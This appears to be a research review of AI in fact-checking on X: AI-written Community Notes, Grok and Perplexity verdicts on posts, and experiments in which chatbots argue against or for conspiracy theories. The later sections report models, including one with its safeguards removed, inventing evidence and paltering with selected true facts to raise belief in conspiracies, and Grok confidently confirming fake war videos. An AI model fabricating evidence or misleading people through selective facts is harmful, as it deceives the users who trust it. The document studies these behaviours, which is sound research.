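AI and human notes do about equally well when they get roughly equal exposure, though both comparisons that show this have weaknesses. Only 102 AI notes had a human note written within half an hour, so the true gap in the last row could be as large as ten points in either direction. The 30-rating filter keeps far more notes, but a note probably attracts extra ratings once X displays it, so the filter partly selects notes that have already succeeded. Raters did reject the bot's notes less often than human notes (1.1% against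 4.1% in the full sample). Other bots in R Street's data may write better notes than this one did, but their doubled display rate is probably due more to the posts they write about than to how well they write.

R Street tried to correct for the shortage of ratings by counting only notes with a final verdict. By that measure, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human notes. It then estimated that if people rated 7,040 neglected AI notes, X would display another 6,193. That estimate looks optimistic because it assumes the neglected notes are as good as the rated ones. Contributors can skip any note, and some of those 7,040 probably lack ratings because people looked at them and didn't think they were worth rating.

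### X becomes the main writer

In autumn 2025, Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing half of them. X was running most of the successful bots itself, although Indicator described the people in control as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In September 2026, Miller and colleagues described X's system, the Community Writer, and reported that it had written 52% of displayed notes in June. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, calculated that the system's six accounts wrote 55% of displayed notes in September, and more than 90% of all notes submitted by AI writers.

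The Community Writer first predicts which posts could earn a displayed note. Two versions of Grok, one with extra post-training on notes that contributors found helpful, then research those posts and write drafts. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, or whose sources don't match a post's picture or video. In June the system produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, and X displayed about 3,600. Once a note is up for rating, the software checks its progress every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

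Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as outside bots and is subject to the same quotas. DiResta points out that outsiders have to pay for Grok and for access to X's data, and that few could afford so many drafts. Raters approve about 9% of the Community Writer's notes. DiResta finds this rate similar to those of other leading bots and worse than those of some of the most prolific humans. Miller and colleagues exclude notes with too few ratings and report a small lead over other bots. Either way, the system's share of displayed notes is mainly due to the number it writes.

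This gives X a lot of influence over which corrections people see, although human approval limits how it could use that influence, because a slanted note would have to get past raters on both sides. But raters can't approve a note that nobody has written, so if X trained its writer to leave certain posts alone, such as those of its owner or its advertisers, the only sign would be an absence of notes, and other writers would have to fill the gap. There is no evidence that X has done this. X publishes the system's code and prompts along with data on notes and ratings, so an outsider could at least compare the posts the Community Writer corrects with similar posts it ignores.

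The concentration would matter less if AI notes added to human ones rather than replacing them, as Miller and colleagues say they do. R Street found that humans went on writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026. In June, 42% of posts with a displayed note had attracted proposals only from AI, and 30% only from humans, so the two partly cover different posts. But X's own figures suggest that displayed human notes have declined. The daily number of displayed notes rose by 86% between September 2025, just before the bots arrived, and September 2026, so 186 are now displayed for every 100 then. If X's accounts write 55% of them, that is about 102, which leaves 84 for everyone else, including other people's bots. In that case, displayed human notes have fallen by at least 16%.

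One possible reason is that the Community Writer often proposes a note before anyone else does. When it and another writer both propose a note on a post, its note is the earliest surviving one 60% of the time. A volunteer who finds a decent note already there has little reason to write another. Skipping such posts would be a sensible use of volunteers' time, but it would also make the scheme more dependent on one company's software.

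### Jokes, borrowed evidence and tired raters

Raters who find an AI note unhelpful most often say it was unnecessary. R Street found this complaint in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings for AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One bot correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Another confirmed that a public figure had been at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Li and Bakker's bot had the same weakness, even though they had told it to look out for satire.

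Among unfavourable ratings in Li and Bakker's data, raters ticked "incorrect" about as often for the bot's notes (24.0%) as for human ones (22.6%), although the bot's notes did better on sources, bias and speculation. A bot with a good record can still get facts wrong. The mistaken note about a video of the "No Kings" protests came from Zesty Walnut Grackle, a bot that is one of the scheme's top contributors.

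Bots may be particularly weak on pictures. Li and Bakker's bot had its largest advantages on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and no clear advantage on AI-generated content. These results don't support R Street's suggestion that AI has a natural advantage in detecting manipulated media, although bots apply that label to posts about three times as often as humans do. Li and Bakker's bot had no reverse image search, and one with better tools might do better.

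Most of the evidence in AI notes comes from reporting and fact-checking done by people. Li and Bakker's bot cited Reuters more than any other source, in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of human-written notes. Human writers relied most on other posts on X. R Street found that AI writers across the scheme relied on news agencies, the BBC and fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. Some bots are designed to depend on fact-checkers. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* documents one that looks for a match in published fact-checks, government data and major news reports, and writes no note on most posts because it doesn't find one.

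DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, explains that bots often can't read the original source because state and local government websites and social networks frequently block automated visitors. If an election official explains on Facebook why a video of ballot counting is innocent, a person can read the explanation at once, but DiResta's bot has to wait until a journalist reports it. On election day, officials may be too busy to publish anything. So although bots can spread existing fact-checks much more widely, they depend on fact-checkers for material, as chatbots do.

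More writers also do little good without more raters. DiResta reports that 88% of all notes are stuck in "needs more ratings", a share that has hardly changed in three years. Among the stuck notes in Miller and colleagues' data, 54% had fewer than ten ratings, too few to be displayed however good they were. Bots do use raters' time more efficiently. R Street calculated that it took 304 ratings to produce each displayed AI note and 908 for each displayed human note, although, as with the display rates, the comparison is affected by differences in the posts that bots and humans wrote notes on. Unnecessary AI notes still took up roughly 6,900 hours of volunteers' time over seven months.

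Slow ratings make notes less useful to readers. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that notes have typically appeared after a post has received about 80% of its engagement. R Street found that the median wait for a verdict was about six hours and almost the same for AI and human notes, so writing notes faster had not sped up verdicts.

R Street proposes adding AI raters, trained to represent different political views and given less weight than human raters. They could clear part of the queue, but they would also weaken the main safeguard, because an AI rater may make the same mistakes as an AI writer, particularly if both learned from the same past ratings. Using AI only to decide which notes humans see first would avoid much of that risk.

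### Does agreement across parties measure truth?

There is some evidence that Community Notes are accurate. *Needs More Ratings* cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and another in which professional fact-checkers agreed with notes from the pilot far more often than they disagreed.

Requiring both political sides to approve a note could filter out false notes, but it could also block true notes that embarrass one side. Suppose that each side approves 60% of true notes, 40% of false notes that suit its politics, and 10% of false notes that don't. If the two sides judge independently, both approve a true note 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and a false one 4% of the time (0.4 × 0.1). The filter works well here because each side rejects most of the false notes that suit the other. But if a true note embarrasses one side so badly that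 this side has only a 10% chance of approving it, both sides approve it just 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1), close to the 4% rate for false notes.

Something like this happened in the Los Angeles mayoral election of 2026. A right-wing influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press results page as it updated and presented the changing numbers as evidence of fraud against Spencer Pratt, a candidate. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed the story, and fact-checkers quickly wrote about it. DiResta found that both humans and bots had submitted notes, but none won approval. AI writers may help a little. In R Street's data, X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on political subjects and 5.7% of human ones, although that gap again reflects both the quality of the notes and the choice of posts. A displayed note is therefore reasonable evidence that a post is misleading,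 but readers can infer almost nothing from the absence of one.

The accuracy studies also predate AI-written notes. People who wrote notes then wanted approval too, but they didn't have software that had learned raters' preferences from past ratings. The Community Writer selects for predicted approval when it chooses posts, filters drafts and deletes notes. Accuracy can earn approval, but so can a neutral tone and a link to a respectable newspaper. If raters seldom check the sources, such a system might learn to produce notes that get the tone and the link right but the facts wrong. The ratings can't show how often this happens, so finding out would require auditing a sample of displayed AI notes against the evidence.

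Organised groups can also distort the ratings. It is probably easier for them to hide a true note than to promote a false one, because a note needs approval from both sides to appear, and hostile ratings from one side can be enough to block it. Indicator found that a group of users coordinated during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from the accounts of Conservative politicians, and that 84 posts, some of them by Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister, lost visible notes at an unusually high rate. A bot that withdraws its own notes after a few bad ratings could make this kind of campaign easier.

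## Asking Grok and Perplexity whether a post is true

Most posts on X never get a Community Note, and the notes that do appear often take hours. A reader who doubts a post can get an answer much sooner by replying "@grok is this true?" Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, then posts a public reply under the question. The AI search engine Perplexity has an account on X that works the same way.

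Grok began answering inside threads on X in March 2025. Indicator reported that "is this true" was the most common message people sent it over the next six months. In March 2026, X added a button that lets users ask this with one tap. By then, tens of thousands of users a day were asking Grok to check posts, according to *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The main studies of the practice use data from before the button was added, so they describe people who took the trouble to type a request.

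### What people ask and who sees the answer

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) made the largest count in *@Grok Is This True?*, using English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity for fact-checks between February and September 2025. They counted 1,671,841 requests in an early version of the paper and 1,555,275 in the newest version, from September 2026. Most concerned politics, economics and current events. In the early version, fact-checking made up 7.6% of everything people asked the two bots.

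*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages from March to May 2025 and used a language model to sort them by purpose. Requests for general information were the most common (36.6%), followed by requests to verify something (17.8%), arguments about opinions (12.5%) and jokes (9.9%). The share for verification is more than double the 7.6% in the other study. The two samples cover different languages and months, and checking a claim is hard to distinguish from asking for background, so neither figure is exact.

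Some people who type "is this true?" aren't looking for an answer. Wack and Warren used a model to classify the requests in their sample from early 2026, and it labelled 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag the bot to mock the person who wrote the post.

Few people use Grok often enough to learn how reliable it is. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 76.8% of users asked only once. Grok's replies are public, but few people other than the asker see them. The median reply had 44 impressions (appearances on somebody's screen) and no likes, reposts or replies. A displayed Community Note, by contrast, appears under the post for everyone who sees it.

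### Posts that never get a public verdict

Most of the posts that people ask about have no Community Note, so the AI's answer is the only advice readers get. Bobek and colleagues traced 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about, and only 4.9% had received a proposed note. Among the posts that users had asked Grok to verify, about 10% had a proposed note, and X displayed a note on only 2.2%. Wack and Warren studied only requests to verify posts that started a thread. They downloaded the notes at least seven months after the requests, which gave volunteers plenty of time to write them, but 84.4% of the 29,294 posts had no proposed or displayed note, and only 3.3% had a displayed one.

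The notes that did appear usually came after somebody had asked Grok. People who wanted a post verified typically asked roughly six hours after it went up, while the first displayed note took a median of 21 hours in Bobek and colleagues' data. Of the 968 posts in Wack and Warren's sample that eventually had a displayed note, only 55 had one before the first request to Grok.

Part of the shortage arises because X never displays notes saying that a post is accurate, though contributors may write them. They wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and 60.6% of the ratings on these notes were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. X stopped giving verdicts on confirming notes in March 2022, after raters often said that the post didn't need a note. It resumed later that year but withheld the "helpful" status that allows display, although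 its documentation says it plans to change this.

Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true". Grok answers whatever people ask, and about half of its definite verdicts are "true". So when people doubt an accurate post, Grok is often the only system that will tell them it is accurate. This is useful if the verdict is right, because rejecting a true claim is a mistake too. Wack and Warren cite experiments in which efforts to fight misinformation also made people more sceptical of accurate information.

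Of the posts that Grok judged true, 1.6% carried a displayed note from volunteers calling them misleading. In 37.4% of these cases, the volunteers didn't dispute the main claim but objected to the framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail. A post with a genuine photograph and an accurate caption may still mislead people if the event happened years ago, so someone who asks only "is this true?" may get a correct answer that doesn't help.

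### Different parties ask different bots

Rand, summarising the early version of the paper, reported that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots rated those posts inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats. Because users chose the posts, these ratings can't show how accurate each party's posts are in general. But Renault and colleagues note that earlier research found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people.

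One worry about Forethought's tools is that each party might adopt a checker that is lenient towards its own side. Republicans did prefer Grok, but its verdicts were not lenient towards them. Mantzarlis also found in March 2026 that Grok still relied on sources such as Wikipedia and Reuters, which Musk has disparaged. Users' choice of bot had split along party lines, but the bots' verdicts had not yet done so. However, xAI can change Grok's instructions at any time.

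In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues tested how people respond to the bots' verdicts. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Reading a bot's fact-check moved people's beliefs towards its verdict about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

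On X the bot's name is always visible, so the polarised result for Grok applies there. The experiment also differs from ordinary use because the researchers decided who would read a fact-check. People who tag a bot already have some doubt, which may make them easier to persuade, unless they are only asking to mock someone. Because beliefs moved towards the verdict, a wrong verdict would probably mislead people.

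### What agreement with fact-checkers can show

To check the bots' verdicts, Renault and colleagues hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the same posts. In the early version of the paper, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves. The newest version uses 188 posts, each rated by three fact-checkers. According to Wack and Warren, who cite it, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap for Grok has shrunk from 9.5 points to 1.4, partly because the fact-checkers agreed with one another less on the larger set of posts.

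It would be a mistake to read 57.9% as Grok's accuracy. When experts disagree, at least one of them is wrong (or the question has no single answer), so a bot can lose marks by being right. A simple model gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose every post has one correct verdict out of three (true, false or mixed). A fact-checker finds it with probability *c*, makes mistakes independently of everyone else, and is equally likely to land on either wrong verdict. Two fact-checkers agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake, which happens with probability

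*c*² + (1 − *c*)² / 2.

For this to equal 59.3%, *c* must be about 75%. If Grok is right with probability *g*, it agrees with a fact-checker with probability

*gc* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *c*) / 2,

and setting this to 57.9% makes *g* about 73%.

| Posts rated | Fact-checkers agree with each other | Grok agrees with a fact-checker | Implied accuracy of a fact-checker | Implied accuracy of Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
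| 100 (early version) | 64.0% | 54.5% | 79% | 65% |
| 188 (newest version) | 59.3% | 57.9% | 75% | 73% |

In this model, even a bot that was always right would agree with a fact-checker only about 75% of the time. The last two columns are only rough estimates, because the assumptions behind them are crude. Some disagreements are probably about whether to call a half-true post "mixed" or "false". Everyone may have the facts right in those cases, so the model would underestimate their accuracy. But Grok and the fact-checkers may also repeat an error from the same news report, which would lead the model to overestimate it. With only 188 posts, the figures could also be off by several percentage points by chance.

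The newest data therefore give little reason to think that Grok-3 was worse at this task than a single professional, and no reason to think that either was very reliable on posts like these. Newer models may do better. Rand reported that on the original 100 posts Grok-4 agreed with fact-checkers 64% of the time, as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. But the researchers ran Grok-4 through the developer interface rather than as the bot on X, so the improvement could come from the newer model or the different setting.

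The comparison with displayed Community Notes is more worrying. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, Glauser (2026) reports Renault and colleagues' finding that the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that notes had marked as misleading. Some of these will be posts that were accurate but lacked context, like the ones in Wack and Warren's data. If they made up the same share here as in that data (37.4%), the bots would have disputed the note's facts on roughly 13% to 18% of all the posts marked as misleading.

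A cautious reader might ask both bots. In the early version of Renault and colleagues' paper, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other false. They differed less sharply on the other 33.8%, for instance because one of them hedged. Without these milder disagreements, the bots agreed on 79% of posts. Wack and Warren got a similar result when they gave Perplexity's model a sample of posts that Grok had already judged. Where Perplexity's model reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of Grok's "false" ones.

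Disagreement of this kind isn't limited to the two bots on X. *Beyond Benchmarks* tested five leading models on 1,000 claims from users of a fact-checking platform, and the models were not unanimous on 63% of them. The disagreement is milder than that figure suggests, because unanimity required all five models to choose the same point on a five-point scale.

If two bots flatly contradict each other, the reader can tell that one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may have found the same falsehood on the web. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a rumour spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X had both confirmed it.

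### Breaking news and fake video

That war was also the first big test of Grok as a fact-checker of breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* looked at about 130,000 posts that Grok wrote between 12 and 15 June 2025 about the conflict. Nearly half were about misinformation and verification.

One user posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, said it was Tel Aviv's, and challenged others to check it with Grok. The video had more than 6.8 million views. People tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 answers. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the answers confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv airport, and another 3% confirmed the damage but placed it at a different airport. Sometimes Grok confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Its answers also cited the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, where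 the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

Anyone who read dozens of these replies would have seen that Grok was guessing. Someone who asked once had about a one in three chance of a wrong confirmation, with nothing to set it apart from a right answer. Nor could the correct replies have done much to stop the video. If each of the 312 reached 44 people, the median that Bobek and colleagues found, all of them together would have reached about 14,000, or 0.2% of the video's views. (Replies under a viral post may do better than the median, but they would have to do several hundred times better to catch up.)

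DFRLab also describes a fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok called it real and cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN reports as support, but these were accurate reports about the war, not the video. A news search can confirm that an attack took place, which makes a fake picture of the attack more believable. Checking the picture itself takes other methods, such as finding where it first appeared or comparing it with the real place.

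Grok did better on a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of its answers, and in all of them Grok said it couldn't verify the claim. This was the right response because there was no good evidence either way, and it would also have served users well on the airport video.

The failures continued after the 2025 models. Mantzarlis lists confident false answers from Grok about the attack at Bondi Beach, the killing of Alex Pretti and US strikes on Iran, and notes that X's head of product had publicly corrected Grok. He advises against trusting it on fast-moving news or images from a conflict, although he accepts that it may be right more often than wrong across all posts. Other chatbots make similar errors. In a 2026 trial of several chatbots, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Most of the chatbots it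 asked wrongly said that an AI-generated image of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real.

ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports more mixed results from the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material, but sometimes answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers such as Factnameh, a Persian-language project. Some of the chatbots in Full Fact's trial also corrected themselves after a few days, often citing Full Fact's articles. The later evidence is mostly individual cases, so it can't show whether Grok's error rate on fake images has fallen since the airport video. It does suggest that the bots' answers still tend to improve after people have checked a claim.

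Cameron Martel, a misinformation researcher whom Glauser interviewed, explains that a language model has no existing information about events still unfolding. Search helps only when somebody has published something reliable. Martel proposes that AI systems pass breaking news and other claims they can't easily verify to human fact-checkers. But users would then have to wait for an answer, and people ask Grok partly to avoid waiting.

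In Wack and Warren's data, 89.8% of the requests that Grok answered concerned the truth of a stated claim, and only 5% concerned whether a picture or video was authentic. A bot can therefore be poor at judging images and still have a decent overall record. A user who has had several good answers about ordinary claims may then trust a wrong answer about a video from a war.

### Is Grok replacing Community Notes?

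Bots do better when humans have already checked a claim, so it matters whether they discourage humans from checking. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, written notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial fall in proposed notes. They suspect that people use the bots as a substitute for Community Notes, but say their data don't show that Grok caused the fall.

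A projection from three months of data is a weak basis for a causal claim. Any other change on X in spring 2025, or an ordinary loss of enthusiasm among contributors, would look like an effect of Grok. Indicator's *Community fact checking on X survived Elon Musk* reported in October 2025 that contributors may have been showing signs of fatigue, which Grok could make worse. Most notes are never published, which would discourage contributors even without Grok.

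Bobek and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. Among posts that people had asked Grok about, the number of questions did not predict whether someone requested a note or whether a note was displayed, after the researchers controlled for the post's popularity, topic and other features. They conclude that the two systems mostly run in parallel and complement each other.

Both findings could be correct. If some volunteers saw Grok answering everywhere and stopped writing notes altogether, notes would become rarer on all posts, including those nobody had asked Grok about. A comparison between posts with many questions and posts with few would not show this decline, but a comparison over time would. Bobek and colleagues also had no data from before the launch, and they say they can't determine whether Grok affects how many notes people write.

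If about 95% of the posts that people bring to Grok never attract a note, most of Grok's answers probably don't replace one, although some of those posts might have had a note if Grok hadn't existed. Wack and Warren's timings also suggest that volunteers still write notes on posts after Grok has dealt with them. Among posts with both a note and a request to Grok, the first note came before the first request 45.5% of the time, and the median note came half an hour after the first request.

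Losing requests and ratings would be more serious than losing writers, because AI can now write notes but only people's ratings can approve them. Requests matter less than they did in early 2025, because asking Grok about a post can now also add it to the feeds that AI writers work from. Lost ratings have no similar substitute, and many notes already get too few ratings to be displayed.

Grok's answers would also become less accurate if the volunteers left. In the airport case, Grok began citing the Community Note within about a minute of the note's first known appearance, and used it 67 times to say that the video was fake. Some replies still called the video real, but accuracy improved because contributors had written a note and enough others had approved it.

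## Conversations that reduce or increase belief in conspiracy theories

People who ask Grok about a post usually get one short reply. In a longer conversation, an AI system can answer the particular reasons someone gives for believing a claim. Psychologists have used such conversations to test whether AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories and, more recently, into them. The researchers told the model in advance which side to argue, so these experiments are much better evidence of how well AI persuades people than of how well it finds the truth.

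### Talking believers out of a theory

Many psychologists have held that conspiracy theories meet needs, such as a sense of control or belonging, so evidence does little to change believers' minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that the evidence presented to believers had been too general. Two people who believe that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job may have different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may address neither person's.

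In the experiments, each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then gave the model the participant's reasons and rating and told it to argue against the theory. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, the participant rated the same sentence again. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

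Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In both, people who had discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial belief. The researchers asked participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and average belief had barely changed. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the fall would have been 12.7 points. Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

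A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims from a sample of conversations, judging 127 true and one misleading. The few participants (1.2%, or about 26 people) who named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, did not become significantly less convinced of it. The model either conceded the facts or had no good evidence against them. This result is encouraging, but the group was small.

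In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern about it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 include 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. The more exact figures given here come from the uncorrected data. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reported that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own, so the main finding seems sound.

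Later experiments suggest that the arguments matter more than who delivers them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the method works even when participants think they are talking to a human. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. One version of the AI tailored its information to each person's claims, and another tailored its appeal to their values. Both reduced belief, with no significant difference between them, and belief fell most among the people most convinced of fraud. Rand reports in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories among 1,224 Americans who believed one, and made participants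 who had disliked Jews view them more favourably.

It is good news for truth-telling AI if facts can persuade even people with strong political or ethnic loyalties. But listeners usually can't check those facts during the conversation, so invented ones might persuade them just as well. Costello, Pennycook and Rand called this an important open question in 2024.

### The same model on the other side

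*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued either against the theory ("debunking") or for it, which the paper calls "bunking". The researchers assigned people to the two chatbots at random, so any difference between the groups should come from the conversations. Comparing believers with sceptics would have mixed the effects of the arguments with existing differences between the people. Because the experiments included only undecided people, they show little about how people with firm views would respond.

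The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to stop refusing harmful requests. The model was instructed to make the most compelling case it could, and was allowed to invent evidence on either side. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the conspiracy theory (bunking) and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it (debunking), but the difference in size could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and the results were much the same. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of bunking conversations, the same rate as the version without safeguards.

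| Version of GPT-4o | Change after bunking | Change after debunking | False claims when bunking | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

One participant in the second experiment half believed that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After a conversation in which GPT-4o made up supporting evidence, this person's belief rose from 49 to 99. Most people moved much less. In the first experiment, 7% of people moved by at least 40 points after bunking, compared with 16% after debunking. Costello and colleagues see this as a possible advantage for truth, but part of the gap may come from the scale. The average participant started at 55, which left more room to fall than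 to rise. Someone who started at 65, for example, couldn't rise by 40 points.

After a bunking conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably given them false information, and a new instance of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the conversation. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The chemtrails believer ended at 10. However, these were ideal conditions for a correction. When a chatbot misleads someone at home, its operator won't normally tell them so a few minutes later and provide a rebuttal based on a transcript of the conversation. The experiments also can't show how long an uncorrected false belief would last, because leaving participants misled would have been unethical.

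People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in whichever direction the chatbot argued, and frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political identity made no reliable difference here, but in the survey Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks labelled as Grok's. Together, these results suggest that partisanship has more effect on which bot people believe than on how open they are to an AI's arguments.

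### Telling the model to use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed the standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". This is a truth constraint, an instruction or trained disposition that lets a model argue only with accurate claims. The instruction cut the effect of bunking by almost two thirds, to 4.6 points, while debunking remained about as effective as before. Another AI model with web access checked the claims and rated far fewer of them false, so GPT-4o could evidently distinguish true claims from false ones well enough to follow the instruction most of the time.

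The constraint worked partly through refusal. In 14.8% of the bunking conversations, the model did not argue for the theory. Often it began to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85.2% the model did argue for the theory, but its case was weaker. If *x* is the average rise in belief in those conversations, then

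0.852*x* − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55,

which makes *x* about 7.8 points, or two thirds of the 11.9 that the unconstrained model achieved. (Costello and colleagues' own comparison gives 64%.) Weaker arguments therefore account for a drop from 11.9 to 7.8, and refusals for the rest of the way down to 4.6. The paper's discussion gives most of the credit to refusals, but by this calculation the two contributed about equally.

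The 7.8 points that remain come mostly from paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. An AI system instructed to convince a resident that the council is hiding its crime figures could say truthfully that the figures came out three weeks late, that the mayor had just replaced the official in charge of them, and that another city was once caught falsifying its own. If it leaves out the software fault that caused the delay, the resident gets a false impression. The truth constraint applied to each claim but not to the conclusion, and an automated check rated 91% of the participants' theories false. Even without the constraint, bunking didn't depend on constant lying. In the quarter of the standard model's conversations with the most accurate claims, belief moved by 11.5 points, about the same as the overall average.

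Evans and colleagues meant their stricter standard, "broadly truthful", to close this gap. The result is also relevant to Forethought's hope that fact-checking tools would improve public debate even if politicians switched to subtler language. If human speakers are anything like GPT-4o, a misleading speaker who gave up false claims would lose about a third of their persuasive power. That would be a worthwhile reduction, but most of the problem would remain, and addressing it would require tools that can detect a misleading selection of facts.

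Costello and colleagues did not register the third experiment separately, and they treat its results as exploratory. They also recruited its participants separately, so people were not randomly assigned to a constrained or unconstrained model. The new participants were about eleven years younger on average than those in the first two experiments. But if they had merely been harder to persuade, debunking should have become weaker too, and it didn't.

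A more practical limit is that whoever writes the system prompt can leave the instruction out, as a company or government that wanted to mislead people would. Protection against such operators has to come from the model's training.

### Four models with permission to lie

The fourth experiment tested whether any developer had trained its model that way. Costello and colleagues assigned 1,272 people to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2. They left each model's usual safeguards in place and allowed it to invent evidence.

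| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Claude, Grok and Gemini shifted belief more than GPT-4o had. When they argued against a theory, belief fell by 17 to 25 points. But when GPT-5.2 was told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. As a result, the people it was assigned to mislead became more sceptical.

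A model like this protects users from businesses or campaigns that build a chatbot on it and write a misleading system prompt. It protects them much less from OpenAI, which decides through training what the model will refuse. Developers also change this behaviour between versions, so the table is a poor guide to how newer models would respond. The table does show that a very capable model can resist such instructions, and that in early 2026 three of four leading developers had not made theirs do so.

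The experiment can't show whether GPT-5.2 was following the evidence or rejecting anything that sounded like a conspiracy theory. In the earlier experiments, only about 2% of the theories were true. At that rate, of the roughly 160 people who talked to a GPT-5.2 instructed to promote their theory, about three would have named a true one, which a truth-telling AI would have to support. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a sample with many more real conspiracies, including some that became public only after the model was trained.

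### Ratings of the AI, and what people would post

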